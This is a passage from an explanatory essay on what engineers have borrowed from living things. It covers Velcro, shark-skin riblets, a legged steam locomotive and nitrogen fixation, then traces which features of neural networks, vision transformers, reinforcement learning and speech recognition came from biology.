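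De Mestral kept all of this. He made the hooks from nylon and replaced the fur with a second strip covered in loops. Ordinary hook-and-loop tape typically holds about 10 newtons per square centimetre against a sliding pull, but only 1 or 2 newtons per centimetre of width against peeling. A patch 5 centimetres square can therefore hold about 25 kilograms against a sideways pull, but a person can peel it open with less than a kilogram of force because peeling loads only one row of hooks at a time.

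The hook-and-loop fastener is about as clear a case as biomimetics has of copying biology helping engineers. The hook does the fastening, and its size, its shape and the fibres it catches are all close to those of the burr. The main difference is durability, because a jacket fastener has to open and close thousands of times, while a burr only has to catch once and stay on until it drops or the animal pulls it off. Nylon suits repeated use better than dried plant tissue.

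### Grooves from shark skin

Tiny scales cover a shark's skin, and on fast species they have fine ridges that run in the direction of the flow. In turbulent water, small whirls near a surface keep sweeping fast fluid onto it, which increases friction. The ridges hinder the sideways part of this motion and keep the whirls above the valleys between the ridges, so the fast fluid rubs mainly on the tips.

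The ridges work only at the right spacing. Engineers express it as a number without units:

s⁺ = s × u / ν

Here s is the distance between ridges, ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, and u is the *friction velocity*, which measures how hard the flow rubs on the surface. Friction is lowest when s⁺ is about 15. For a shark sprinting at 10 metres per second, u is roughly 0.4 metres per second and ν about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, so the best spacing is about 0.04 millimetres. For an airliner at cruising height, u is about 8 and ν about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the best spacing is about 0.075 millimetres. An airliner is many times longer than a shark and flies through air, but its best spacing is only about twice the shark's.

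In the laboratory, Dietrich Bechert's team in Berlin cut friction by almost 10 per cent with thin, straight ribs. When the team imitated shark skin more closely, with short ribs staggered like separate scales, the best reduction was about 7 per cent.

Savings in service are much smaller. Friction causes only about half of an airliner's drag, and windows, doors and leading edges have to stay bare. If grooves cover 70 per cent of the surface, the laboratory's 10 per cent reduction in friction becomes 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.5 per cent of total drag, before allowing for dirt, wear and imperfect spacing. Airbus covered about 70 per cent of an A320 with grooved film and measured a drag reduction of less than 2 per cent. Lufthansa Technik, which sells such a film for the Boeing 777, puts the fuel saving at about 1 per cent. That is a tenth of the figure people usually quote, but it is still worth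 having on an aircraft that burns many tonnes of fuel a day.

Sharks may not have come first here either. NASA engineers published tests of small lengthwise fins in 1978, four years before the palaeontologist Wolf-Ernst Reif and a colleague explained the ridges of fast sharks in terms of water flow. Sharks encouraged the later German work, but engineers would probably have developed grooved surfaces without them, so I would call the help modest.

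### A locomotive with legs

In 1813 William Brunton, an engineer at the Butterley ironworks in Derbyshire, patented a steam locomotive he called the Mechanical Traveller or Steam Horse. It ran along rails on four wheels, and two mechanical legs at the back pushed it forward. Amusing Planet's *The Locomotive That Walked* (2020) compares this to a man pushing a cart uphill. Futility Closet's *Steps Ahead* (2016) gives the locomotive's speed as about 3 miles per hour.

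As the name suggests, the machine did in a sense imitate an animal, but Brunton had a practical reason for adding legs. Many engineers doubted that a smooth iron wheel could grip a smooth iron rail well enough to pull a load uphill. Wikipedia's *Steam Horse locomotive* notes that the Butterley company's line at Crich climbed at 1 in 50, when even a believer in smooth wheels thought 1 in 100 was the limit. The same article is wrong that nobody believed in smooth wheels before 1813, since Richard Trevithick had run a locomotive on them in 1804. In 1812 John Blenkinsop had addressed the same doubt without copying an animal, by using a toothed wheel that engaged a toothed rail. Brunton also still used wheels to carry and balance the engine. So he probably started with the worry about grip and added legs to solve it.

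The worry was exaggerated, as a rough calculation shows. An engine of weight W can push with a force of at most μW before its wheels slip, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Moving a train of total weight T up a slope of 1 in 50 takes about T/50 to overcome gravity and perhaps T/200 to overcome rolling resistance. Setting the two equal gives:

T / W = μ / (0.02 + 0.005) = 40μ

The coefficient of friction, μ, is about 0.2 on dry iron, so the engine could move a total of eight times its own weight, including itself. On wet iron, the total might fall to four times its weight. William Hedley, who managed a colliery at Wylam, settled the matter by having men turn the wheels of a weighted carriage by hand and finding how much it could pull before the wheels slipped.

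Brunton's machine worked at Newbottle colliery in County Durham until 31 July 1815, when its boiler exploded. Futility Closet reports sixteen deaths, while Science Museum Group's *Brunton, William 1777* reports "several" and blames a careless driver. The legs didn't cause the explosion, and without it Brunton might have gone on improving them for years, but they would still have lost to wheels. A wheel on a rail carries its load without lifting it, while a leg has to stop, swing forward and start again at every step.

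By the definition used here, copying misled Brunton, because he put effort into a feature that later locomotives dropped. But it hardly delayed the railways. His engine for Butterley cost £240, and at about the same time others were showing that smooth wheels were good enough. His underlying mistake was about friction, so knowing more zoology would not have corrected it.

Rails also remove most of the reason for having legs. Animals evolved on ground with rocks, mud and fallen trees, where a foot needs only separate footholds but a wheel needs a continuous path. Engineers have returned to legs for similar places. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot climbs stairs and carries about 14 kilograms, and in 2021 a team using four-legged ANYmal robots won a tunnel and cave exploration competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Spot's top speed of about 1.6 metres per second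 is barely faster than Brunton's engine, and its battery lasts about an hour and a half. Its owners accept these limits because a cart couldn't make the trip. Some newer robots have wheels at the ends of their legs to roll on floors and step over obstacles.

### Two ways to make ammonia

Plants need nitrogen but can't use it as it occurs in the air, where a very strong triple bond holds the atoms together in pairs. Certain bacteria break the bond and make ammonia, using an enzyme called nitrogenase. Fertiliser factories make the same substance by the Haber-Bosch process, which Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909 and the chemical company BASF put into production in 1913. The two reactions are:

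Factory: N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Enzyme: N₂ + 8H⁺ + 8e⁻ + 16 ATP → 2NH₃ + H₂ + 16 ADP + 16 phosphate

ATP is the molecule that cells use to deliver energy, and ADP and phosphate are what remain of it afterwards.

In the factory, engineers first make hydrogen, usually from natural gas and steam. They pass it with nitrogen over an iron catalyst, where the nitrogen molecules split into separate atoms, which pick up hydrogen one atom at a time. Low temperatures favour ammonia but make the catalyst too slow, so the engineers heat the gases and compensate with high pressure. High pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two.

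A helper protein passes electrons from the cell's food one by one to the enzyme's cluster of iron, sulphur and usually molybdenum atoms, using two molecules of ATP for each electron. The nitrogen stays bound to the cluster and appears to gain hydrogen before its two atoms fully separate, which avoids splitting the triple bond in one energy-intensive step.

| | Nitrogenase | Haber-Bosch |
|---|---|---|
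| Temperature | that of the soil or the cell | 400 to 500 °C |
| Pressure | about 1 atmosphere | 100 to 300 atmospheres |
| Energy per mole of ammonia | roughly 700 to 900 kJ | roughly 480 kJ in an efficient gas-fed plant |
| Rate | about one nitrogen molecule per second at each active site | up to about 3,000 tonnes of ammonia a day in a large plant |

The enzyme uses more energy than the factory to make the same amount of ammonia. Its eight electrons carry about as much energy as four molecules of hydrogen, or some 470 kilojoules per mole of ammonia, and the ATP adds 250 to 400, for a total of roughly 720 to 870. The factory uses 480, including the gas that supplies its hydrogen. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva (2009) write in *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* that living nature is energy-efficient and avoids extremes of temperature, but for ammonia only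 the second claim holds.

Any process that makes ammonia from air and water must supply at least 340 kilojoules per mole, and both totals are within about a factor of three of that minimum. So the enzyme would have given engineers a fair estimate of the energy required, although it was no use as a guide to the design.

BASF could not have copied the enzyme, nitrogenase, because biochemists did not get it to work reliably outside living cells until 1960 or work out its structure until 1992. It would also have been impractical, because oxygen destroys it and it uses about 240 kilograms of ATP to make each kilogram of ammonia. A cell constantly rebuilds its ATP from food. A factory making 3,000 tonnes of ammonia a day would need roughly a hundred tonnes of the pure protein and a replacement for most of the cell's metabolism.

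BASF could ignore all this because it wanted only the product. Ammonia from a steel reactor is identical to ammonia from a bacterium, and crops grow equally well on either. Steel vessels also allowed BASF to use temperatures and pressures that no bacterium could survive. Copying neither helped nor misled the company, since its process borrowed nothing from the organism. Chemists still study nitrogenase in the hope of making ammonia in small factories near farms, where mild temperatures and pressures would matter more.

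### A count of design solutions

Five stories chosen for being well documented can support almost any theory of copying. The science writer Philip Ball complains that the debate over biomimicry relies too much on anecdotes, and he recommends a more systematic study by Julian Vincent's group at the University of Bath. Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, compared how engineers and organisms resolve the same kinds of design conflict and found only 12 per cent similarity.

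They started from TRIZ, a problem-solving method that the Russian inventor Genrich Altshuller drew from a very large number of patents. A TRIZ user describes a problem as a conflict, such as wanting a structure to be both stiff and flexible. The user then looks up the conflict in a 39-by-39 table to find which of 40 "inventive principles" have resolved it before. One principle is to divide the object into parts, as in a suit of armour with stiff plates and hinges.

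Vincent's group reduced the table's rows and columns to the same six categories: substance, structure, energy, information, space and time. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, who both worked on the study, say the group then analysed 500 biological phenomena covering more than 270 functions, and sorted about 2,500 conflicts into a second table of the same shape. The similarity between the two tables was 0.12, on a scale where identical tables would score 1.

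Their printed tables allow a rough check. The engineering table has 144 entries and the biological one has 190, and 33 entries list the same principle in the same cell of both. That is 33 out of 301 distinct entries, or 0.11, close to the published figure. If the principles in each cell had been drawn at random from the forty, about 19 would have matched, for a score of 0.06. The overlap is small, but nearly twice what chance would produce.

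The group also found that engineers and organisms use energy differently. Vincent reports that for systems between a micrometre and a centimetre in size, engineers solve 70 per cent of problems by manipulating energy, for example by heating something to speed up a reaction. Organisms do so no more than 5 per cent of the time and rely more on information and structure. (A later review, *Organismal Design and Biomimetics*, gives the engineers' share as 60 per cent.) These figures are shares of solutions, not amounts of energy, so they are consistent with the enzyme's high energy use.

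The 12 per cent figure is weakly supported. In *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs* (2023), Vincent himself wrote that he knew of no record of which patents lay behind the TRIZ table, and that nobody had tested its categories statistically. His group also had to decide which principle each organism illustrated, and another group might have decided differently. The study compares solutions but doesn't measure how well they work when copied. A low overlap could mean that biology offers many ideas engineers have missed, or that most of its solutions don't suit engineers' materials and purposes.

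Insects sense the load on their outer skeleton through small holes that change shape under strain, an idea engineers missed. An engineer would normally avoid a hole there because cracks start at holes, and would instead glue on a strain gauge, which Vincent says is less sensitive.

### What has to match

A mechanism transfers most easily when the machine resembles the organism in scale, materials, operating conditions and goal. The fastener resembles the burr in nearly all of these ways, while the ammonia plant resembles the enzyme in almost none of them.

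*Organismal Design and Biomimetics* points out that engineers have no general rules for moving a design from one scale to another, because the rules depend on how the design works. Comparing lengths alone can mislead. For riblets, the relevant measure is their spacing relative to the small whirls in the flow, which is similar for a shark and an airliner. For a burr, it is the size of the hook relative to the fibre, so a hook enlarged a hundred times would slide off wool, though it would catch on branches.

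A surgical probe successfully copied a wasp's drilling mechanism but needed a different material. Some wasps lay their eggs deep inside wood through a tube about a millimetre wide, which is too slender for the insect to just push in. The tube has three parts that slide along one another. Backward-pointing teeth anchor two of them in the hole while the wasp pushes the third further in, and then the parts change roles. Ferdinando Rodriguez y Baena at Imperial College London used this mechanism in a probe that can steer around blood vessels in the brain. The wasp's tube is very stiff, but the probe had to be very soft to bend around the vessels. Vincent admits that he and a colleague, who had analysed the wasp, didn't realise the probe must match the stiffness of whatever it enters. He adds that comparing the wasp with related species that drill into soft plants might have shown them this.

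Engineers can sometimes create the operating conditions they need. Railway builders laid smooth track, which made legs unnecessary, and BASF built steel vessels for reactions that would kill a cell. But engineers can't smooth the floor of every cave or collapsed building in advance, so a robot entering one has to cross much the same rough ground as an animal would.

Where the match is poor, an engineer may still be able to borrow something more general. Designers of fixed wings kept the curve of a bird's wing but not the flapping. Brunel's tunnel was more than a thousand times wider than a shipworm's burrow and ran through mud instead of oak. Hardly any detail of the animal would have been useful under those conditions, but protecting the digging face and lining the tunnel close behind it still worked.

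How much of an organism's mechanism is worth copying depends on the goal. Engineers who only need a product, such as ammonia, can use any process that makes it cheaply. Copying is more likely to be worthwhile when a machine has to work in the organism's own surroundings, as a probe does in living tissue or a robot on a hillside, because it meets many of the same obstacles.

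## Neural networks: what came from the brain and what did not

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by the *weight* of its connection, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. As with Brunel's shield, engineers kept an arrangement found in an animal and left out nearly everything else.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as logic devices that are either on or off. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by strengthening the connections it uses. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, combined the two ideas in a machine that adjusted its weights according to whether its predictions were right. This was already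 a departure from Hebb's rule, in which mistakes play no part.

The 1943 account was poor biology. The historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish", citing a neuron in maggots that only signals that the body has stretched. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the maggot stretches, so it isn't simply on or off. But the engineers needed only the principle that a network can store what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. That works in a machine whether or not McCulloch and Pitts were right about neurons, just as Wilbur Wright's twisted wing would have worked even if he had misread the buzzards.

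### From the cat's visual cortex to the neocognitron

Engineers took something much more specific from the study of vision. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, the part of the brain's surface that first receives signals from the eyes. The cells did not respond to circular spots. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that after several hours with one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot.

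Hubel and Wiesel then distinguished two types of cell. A *simple cell* responds to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains that it roughly adds up the light in some regions of its small patch of the visual field and subtracts the light in others. A *complex cell* also prefers one angle but responds to an edge anywhere within a wider area. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each simple cell collects signals from several input cells whose patches lie in a line, according to *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model*. Several simple cells with the same preferred angle would then feed one complex cell.

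Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this scheme into a program in 1980. His *neocognitron* alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected features, with layers of "C-cells", which responded if a feature appeared anywhere nearby. Later layers combined the features into larger shapes, so the program could recognise a handwritten digit that had moved or changed shape slightly. Fukushima also gave every S-cell in a sheet the same weights, so that a feature learned in one place could be detected everywhere. This exact copying was an engineering addition. Hubel and Wiesel had found many cells with similar preferences at different positions, but neurons have no known way of keeping their connections identical.

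### Local connections, shared weights and pooling

A small example shows what each part of this design does. Take a picture of five rows by five columns, in which 0 is dark and 1 is light. It contains one vertical edge, so every row reads:

0 0 1 1 1

A detector looks at a square of two by two pixels. It multiplies the two left-hand pixels by −1 and the two right-hand ones by +1, and adds the four results. Sliding it over the whole picture produces a map of four rows by four columns, in which every row reads:

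0 2 0 0

The 2 marks the edge. *Pooling* then divides the map into blocks of two by two and keeps only the largest number in each, which leaves two rows of 2 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the rows of the map become 2 0 0 0, and pooling still gives 2 0. If it moves one pixel to the right, the 2 crosses into the next block and the result changes to 0 2. One round of pooling therefore removes the effect of some small shifts but not others, and a network needs several rounds to tolerate larger ones.

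The design also greatly reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. If each of the 16 numbers in the map depended on all 25 pixels, there would be 400 weights. *Local connections*, which let each number depend on only four pixels, reduce this to 64, and *shared weights* reduce it to four. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, connecting every input to every number in a map of the same size would take about 7.6 billion weights, while a shared detector three pixels square needs 27.

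A network with fewer separate weights can learn from fewer examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a *convolutional network*, a network of these sliding detectors, to read handwritten postcodes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights. After training on 7,291 digits, it misread 5 per cent of about 2,000 new ones. LeCun kept Fukushima's layout but set the weights by backpropagation, an error-correction method that owed little to the brain.

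Twenty-three years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition for recognising photographs. It had 60 million weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures for five or six days on two graphics cards. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) dates the deep learning revolution from this result.

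By the test used here, copying helped. Fukushima credited Hubel and Wiesel for the layout, and the network that won in 2012 still used it. Engineers might have reached it without Hubel and Wiesel's research on cats, because a cup looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture and sliding filters were already common in image processing. But Fukushima's version, which alternated detection and pooling layers, already existed for LeCun to improve in the 1980s.

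### The vision transformer

Local connections and shared weights are an *inductive bias*, an assumption built into a learning system before it sees any data. The designers assume that nearby pixels are related and that a feature means the same thing everywhere in the image. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested how much of this bias a network needs. They took the *transformer*, a design from language processing, and changed it as little as possible to handle images.

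Their vision transformer, or ViT, cuts a picture into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a list of 196 patches. It then applies *attention*, which lets every patch draw information from every other. From each patch the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all of them:

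A = softmax(q·k / √D)

Here D is the length of the lists, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The patch then receives the average of all the values v, weighted by these shares. The formula does not use the distance between patches, and before training the network has no information about which patches are neighbours.

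Dosovitskiy's team trained the same ViT on three collections of labelled pictures and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. They compared it with ResNet152x4, a large convolutional network that Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues had trained on the same three collections in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019).

| Training pictures | Convolutional network | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16 with higher resolution and averaged weights |
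|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.30% | 76.53% | not reported |
| 14 million | 85.39% | 85.15% | 85.30% |
| 300 million | 87.54% | 87.12% | 87.76% |

With 1.3 million pictures, the transformer was almost five percentage points behind. With 14 million it had nearly caught up, and with 300 million and the refinements in the last column, it led by only 0.2 points. A bigger transformer, ViT-H/14, reached 88.55 per cent. Size helped only when there was enough data. On the smallest collection, ViT-L/16 did worse than a model less than a third as large.

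The reduction in computation was more striking than the gain in accuracy. Training ViT-L/16 on the largest collection took 680 core-days on Google's chips, compared with 9,900 for the convolutional network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that differences in training methods could account for part of this gap. When they trained both designs themselves under similar conditions, the transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

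The trained transformer had learned to represent neighbouring patches in similar ways, and parts of its first layers drew mainly on nearby patches, much as a convolutional network does. So with enough pictures, training produced some of the structure that Fukushima and LeCun had put in by hand.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) overstates the case when it concludes that large vision transformers beat convolutional networks "by a significant margin". In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a purely convolutional network on about 4 billion pictures and reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet, using about 110,000 core-hours. They estimate that a vision transformer scoring 90.2 per cent would have needed about 120,000 on the same chips. Their network suited those chips particularly well, but the result still undermines the idea that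 convolution limits large systems. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) adds that several later vision transformers restricted attention to small windows, which made them behave more like convolutional networks again.

Local connections and pooling, the parts of the design that came most directly from studies of cat vision, have therefore become optional. Networks still use shared weights, which neurons don't have. A vision transformer, for example, applies the same weights to every patch of an image.

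### What vision systems used in 2025 and 2026

Most recent systems that handle both pictures and text contain a separate *vision encoder*, a network that turns the picture into a form the language model can use. The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about how those models process pictures, so the evidence comes mainly from open ones. The encoder is usually a vision transformer. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which covers a model of about a trillion weights, and *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) each describe one, and *FineViT* (2026) lists others in the Qwen and Seed families. Convolutional networks are still used where computing power is limited. For example, Siméoni's team at Meta trained a vision transformer with 7 billion weights and used it to train smaller models, some of them convolutional.

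Some developers have begun to remove the encoder as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models, four of which use vision transformers as encoders. In the fifth, which has 12 billion weights, patches of raw pixels enter the language model after a single multiplication. This model scores 69.1 per cent on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about pictures, between the next smaller model (52.6) and the next larger (73.8). That is about what you would expect from its size, so removing the encoder can't have lowered its score very much. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the model's early and middle layers perform the missing encoder's function.

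Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, made a more controlled comparison by training matched models of eleven sizes with and without an encoder. At the largest budget they analysed, the models without one needed about 1.6 times as much training compute to perform equally well on material with pictures. The gap was shrinking, and they predict that it will close at around 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP they estimate a recent leading model used. This prediction extends beyond their measurements. They also expect the gap to close much later for describing photographs and reading text in pictures than for scientific diagrams.

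Smaller models still benefit from the extra structure of an encoder. In one comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a model with an encoder averaged 44.4 per cent on questions about pictures, while one without it averaged 39.0 per cent. On questions about scanned documents, the scores were 35.6 and 18.0 per cent. The encoder started untrained, so earlier training on other pictures can't explain the difference.

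### Backpropagation and attention

Rosenblatt could train only one layer of weights. Training a network with several layers requires working out how much each weight contributed to a mistake, including weights far from the output. *Backpropagation* does this by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output.

Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections in a row, with weights of 0.5 and 2. The signal becomes 0.5 and then 1, but the correct output is 2. If the error is half the square of the difference, its slope is −2 for the first weight and −0.5 for the second. The first weight's slope is steeper because the second connection doubles any change made before it. Moving each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size changes the weights to 0.7 and 2.05, which raises the output from 1 to 1.435.

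To correct the first weight, the procedure needs the exact value of the second. A computer can look it up, but a synapse, the junction between two neurons, carries its main signals in one direction, and nobody has found a way for a neuron to learn the exact strengths of synapses further along. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can still learn if the corrections travel back through fixed random weights instead. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap and others tested several such methods, which a brain could more plausibly use, on ImageNet, and they did far worse than backpropagation. The brain may do a rough version of backpropagation, but the engineers who developed the method did not get it from the brain, and Quanta Magazine likewise describes it as not directly based in neuroscience.

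Attention has even less to do with the brain, despite its name. Researchers introduced it in 2014 to help translation programs find the relevant words in a sentence. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that attention in these networks measures how strongly pairs of words are related, which is not what psychologists mean by the term. Attention also multiplies one set of activity levels by another, which would be awkward for neurons, whereas most network operations multiply activity by fixed weights.

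Elsewhere, The Transmitter gives neuroscience more credit. It lists dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, as inspired by the failure of synapses to transmit. Dropout's inventors compared it with sexual reproduction, in which a gene has to work alongside a random set of partners. A resemblance to the brain is easy to notice after a technique has been invented, so it is weak evidence that the idea was borrowed.

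| Feature | Main source | Role in a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Units with weighted connections | Neuroscience | Kept |
| Learning by changing connections | Neuroscience | Kept, with a different rule |
| Many layers, from edges to objects | Neuroscience | Layers kept; their tasks are learned |
| Local connections | Neuroscience | Mostly dropped |
| Pooling | Neuroscience | Optional |
| Identical shared weights | Engineering | Kept |
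| Backpropagation | Calculus | Kept |
| Attention | Machine translation | Central |

### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

In one case the main influence ran from computing to neuroscience. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were studying how a program could learn from rewards that arrive late. They started from psychologists' models of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns when events surprise it. In *temporal-difference learning*, the program keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come from each situation. After every step it calculates an error:

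δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of δ to V(now), so it can learn from each step without waiting for the final outcome.

In a simple example, a light comes on at random moments, juice worth 1 follows a second later, and γ is 1. At first every estimate is zero, so the error δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After many trials, V is 1 once the light is on. The light itself is still unpredictable, so δ is 1 when it appears. When the juice arrives, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, δ is −1.

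Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in monkeys. Cells that release the chemical dopamine fired at first in response to juice, later in response to the signal that predicted it, and briefly stopped firing when expected juice did not come. This was puzzling if dopamine simply signalled pleasure. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the cells broadcast the temporal-difference error. Sutton and Barto hadn't known about these recordings when they devised the method, so the match suggests that brains and programs can reach similar solutions to the same problem.

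A second prediction came from computing in 2020. AI researchers had found that programs learn better if they estimate a range of possible rewards instead of an average. Will Dabney and colleagues looked for this in mice and found that the activity of some dopamine cells fits a higher predicted reward than the activity of others. The theory still has critics. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued from measurements in mice that dopamine activity better fits a process that looks back from a reward to find its cause.

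### Speech recognition: expert rules against statistics

AI researchers have often tried to copy what human experts know instead of copying neurons. In speech recognition, that meant linguists' knowledge of sounds and grammar. In 1971 ARPA (now DARPA) began a speech understanding programme in which most teams relied on stored templates and hand-written rules. IBM started its own group at about the same time, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, soon took it over. In his 2009 talk *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek recalls how the group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel.

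The recogniser hears a sound A and looks for the sequence of words W that is most probable given that sound. Bayes' rule gives:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

The sound is the same whichever words the recogniser considers, so it can ignore P(A) and choose the W with the largest value of:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The *acoustic model* supplies P(A | W), the probability that someone saying the words W would make the sound A. The *language model* supplies P(W), the probability that anyone would say those words. Suppose a recording fits "the chips left port" slightly better than "the ships left port", with acoustic probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0003. If the sentence about ships is twenty times as common, it is still 15 times as probable given the recording.

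The group had to get P(W) from somewhere. One of its linguists, Stan Petrick, offered to "just make a little grammar", but never did. The team instead used *trigrams*, which predict each word from the two before it, and estimated the probabilities by counting words in a large body of text. Many perfectly good sequences of three words never occur in any given text, and a count of zero would rule them out. So the team blended three frequencies:

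P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The λs add up to 1. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word that never followed this pair, but follows the second word 2 per cent of the time and makes up 0.1 per cent of the text, gets a probability of 0.0061.

IBM didn't compete in ARPA's programme, so there was no direct contest. Jelinek compares the difficulty of the tasks by their *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser must choose between at each point. ARPA's task had a perplexity of 2 and IBM's first task about 7, so a ten-word sentence had about a thousand possibilities in ARPA's task and about 280 million in IBM's. IBM then moved to ordinary office correspondence and by 1984 had Tangora, which had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and worked in nearly real time. Speakers had to pause between words, and the team had to train the system for each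 speaker.

Jelinek thought Dragon, a statistical system by James and Janet Baker, was clearly the best in ARPA's programme. But Harpy was the system that officially met the programme's targets. Like Dragon, it searched a network of possible sentences, but it filled that network with hand-coded knowledge. The statistical method won later, and more gradually than it sounds in retrospect. In 1988 a reviewer rejected the IBM group's first paper on statistical translation, remarking that "the crude force of computers is not science". Chelba (2010), in *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, quotes a researcher trained in formal grammar who was sure in 1984 that Jelinek's approach could not be useful, but later adopted it.

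Rabiner and Juang (2004), in *Statistical Methods for the Recognition and Understanding of Speech*, wrote that linguistics and phonetics had brought "remarkably little success". They reported that a system AT&T introduced in 1992 to handle operator calls saved about $300 million a year and eliminated about 6,600 jobs.

The statistical systems kept some expert knowledge. They used a pronunciation dictionary to build words from about fifty basic speech sounds, and they described sound with measurements that partly imitate the human ear, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. Jelinek's group expected grammar to help eventually, and in 1987 it paid for a large collection of parsed sentences. But the systems now used data to set how much each piece of knowledge counted. Even the imitation of the ear is becoming optional. The two smallest Gemma 4 models use it, but the 12-billion-weight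 model takes in raw sound, 640 numbers for every 40 milliseconds.

### The bitter lesson and NeuroAI

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build what they know about a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress slows, and a more general method that can use ever more computing power overtakes their approach. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers find it satisfying to put their own understanding into a machine. Smith and colleagues say their experiments reinforce the lesson, since data and computation mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention.

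Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun, draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that rejects the flight analogy. They call for a "NeuroAI" programme in which researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI would look for further principles in the brain. They argue that today's systems do well at language and games but remain far behind animals at moving and acting in the world, abilities that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. They propose an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does.

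The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, and disagree mainly over how much a designer should specify before learning starts. Sutton's temporal-difference learning came partly from animal psychology, and he accepts general methods of learning wherever they come from. He objects to building in the *contents* of a mind, such as rules of grammar or a list of useful shapes. Zador's group would build in some structure because animals are born with it. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth, long before it could have learned how by trial and error.

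Both sides can cite convolution. Zador's group counts it as a contribution from neuroscience, while Sutton lists it among the few assumptions that modern vision systems still make. A year after he wrote, the vision transformer removed most of that assumption, which supports him. But convolutional networks dominated tests of computer vision for almost a decade after AlexNet, before anyone had shown that a network trained on enough pictures could do without convolution. Sutton's lesson is about the long run, and an engineer with 1.3 million pictures and a deadline would still have done better using convolution, which was inspired by studies of the cat's visual system.

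The case for NeuroAI is therefore strongest where data are hard to collect, as they are for robots that have to learn by moving about. Its recent record is weak, since engineers developed the transformer and most of the techniques for training it. Supporters can reply that neuroscience takes time to produce useful results, as half a century separated Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats from AlexNet. Researchers are still trying to add more biology to networks. Quanta Magazine reports that Srikanth Ramaswamy's group improved how well networks learned by letting artificial neurons fire at different rates, but it calls the work preliminary.

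### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

Supporters of closer imitation often point to the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts. Ramaswamy told Quanta that no neural network could ever operate on so little. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the smallest Gemma 4 model fits into 0.8 gigabytes and can run on a phone, which uses a few watts. But that model is far less capable than the largest ones, which nobody runs on 20 watts.

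*Neuromorphic* engineers try to close the gap by copying how neurons communicate. In a spiking network, each unit has a charge that leaks away over time and grows with each input. When the charge passes a threshold, the unit sends a brief pulse, or spike, and resets. Between spikes it sends nothing, so the units it feeds have nothing to calculate. When a spike arrives, they only add a weight, whereas an ordinary network would first multiply the weight by the input.

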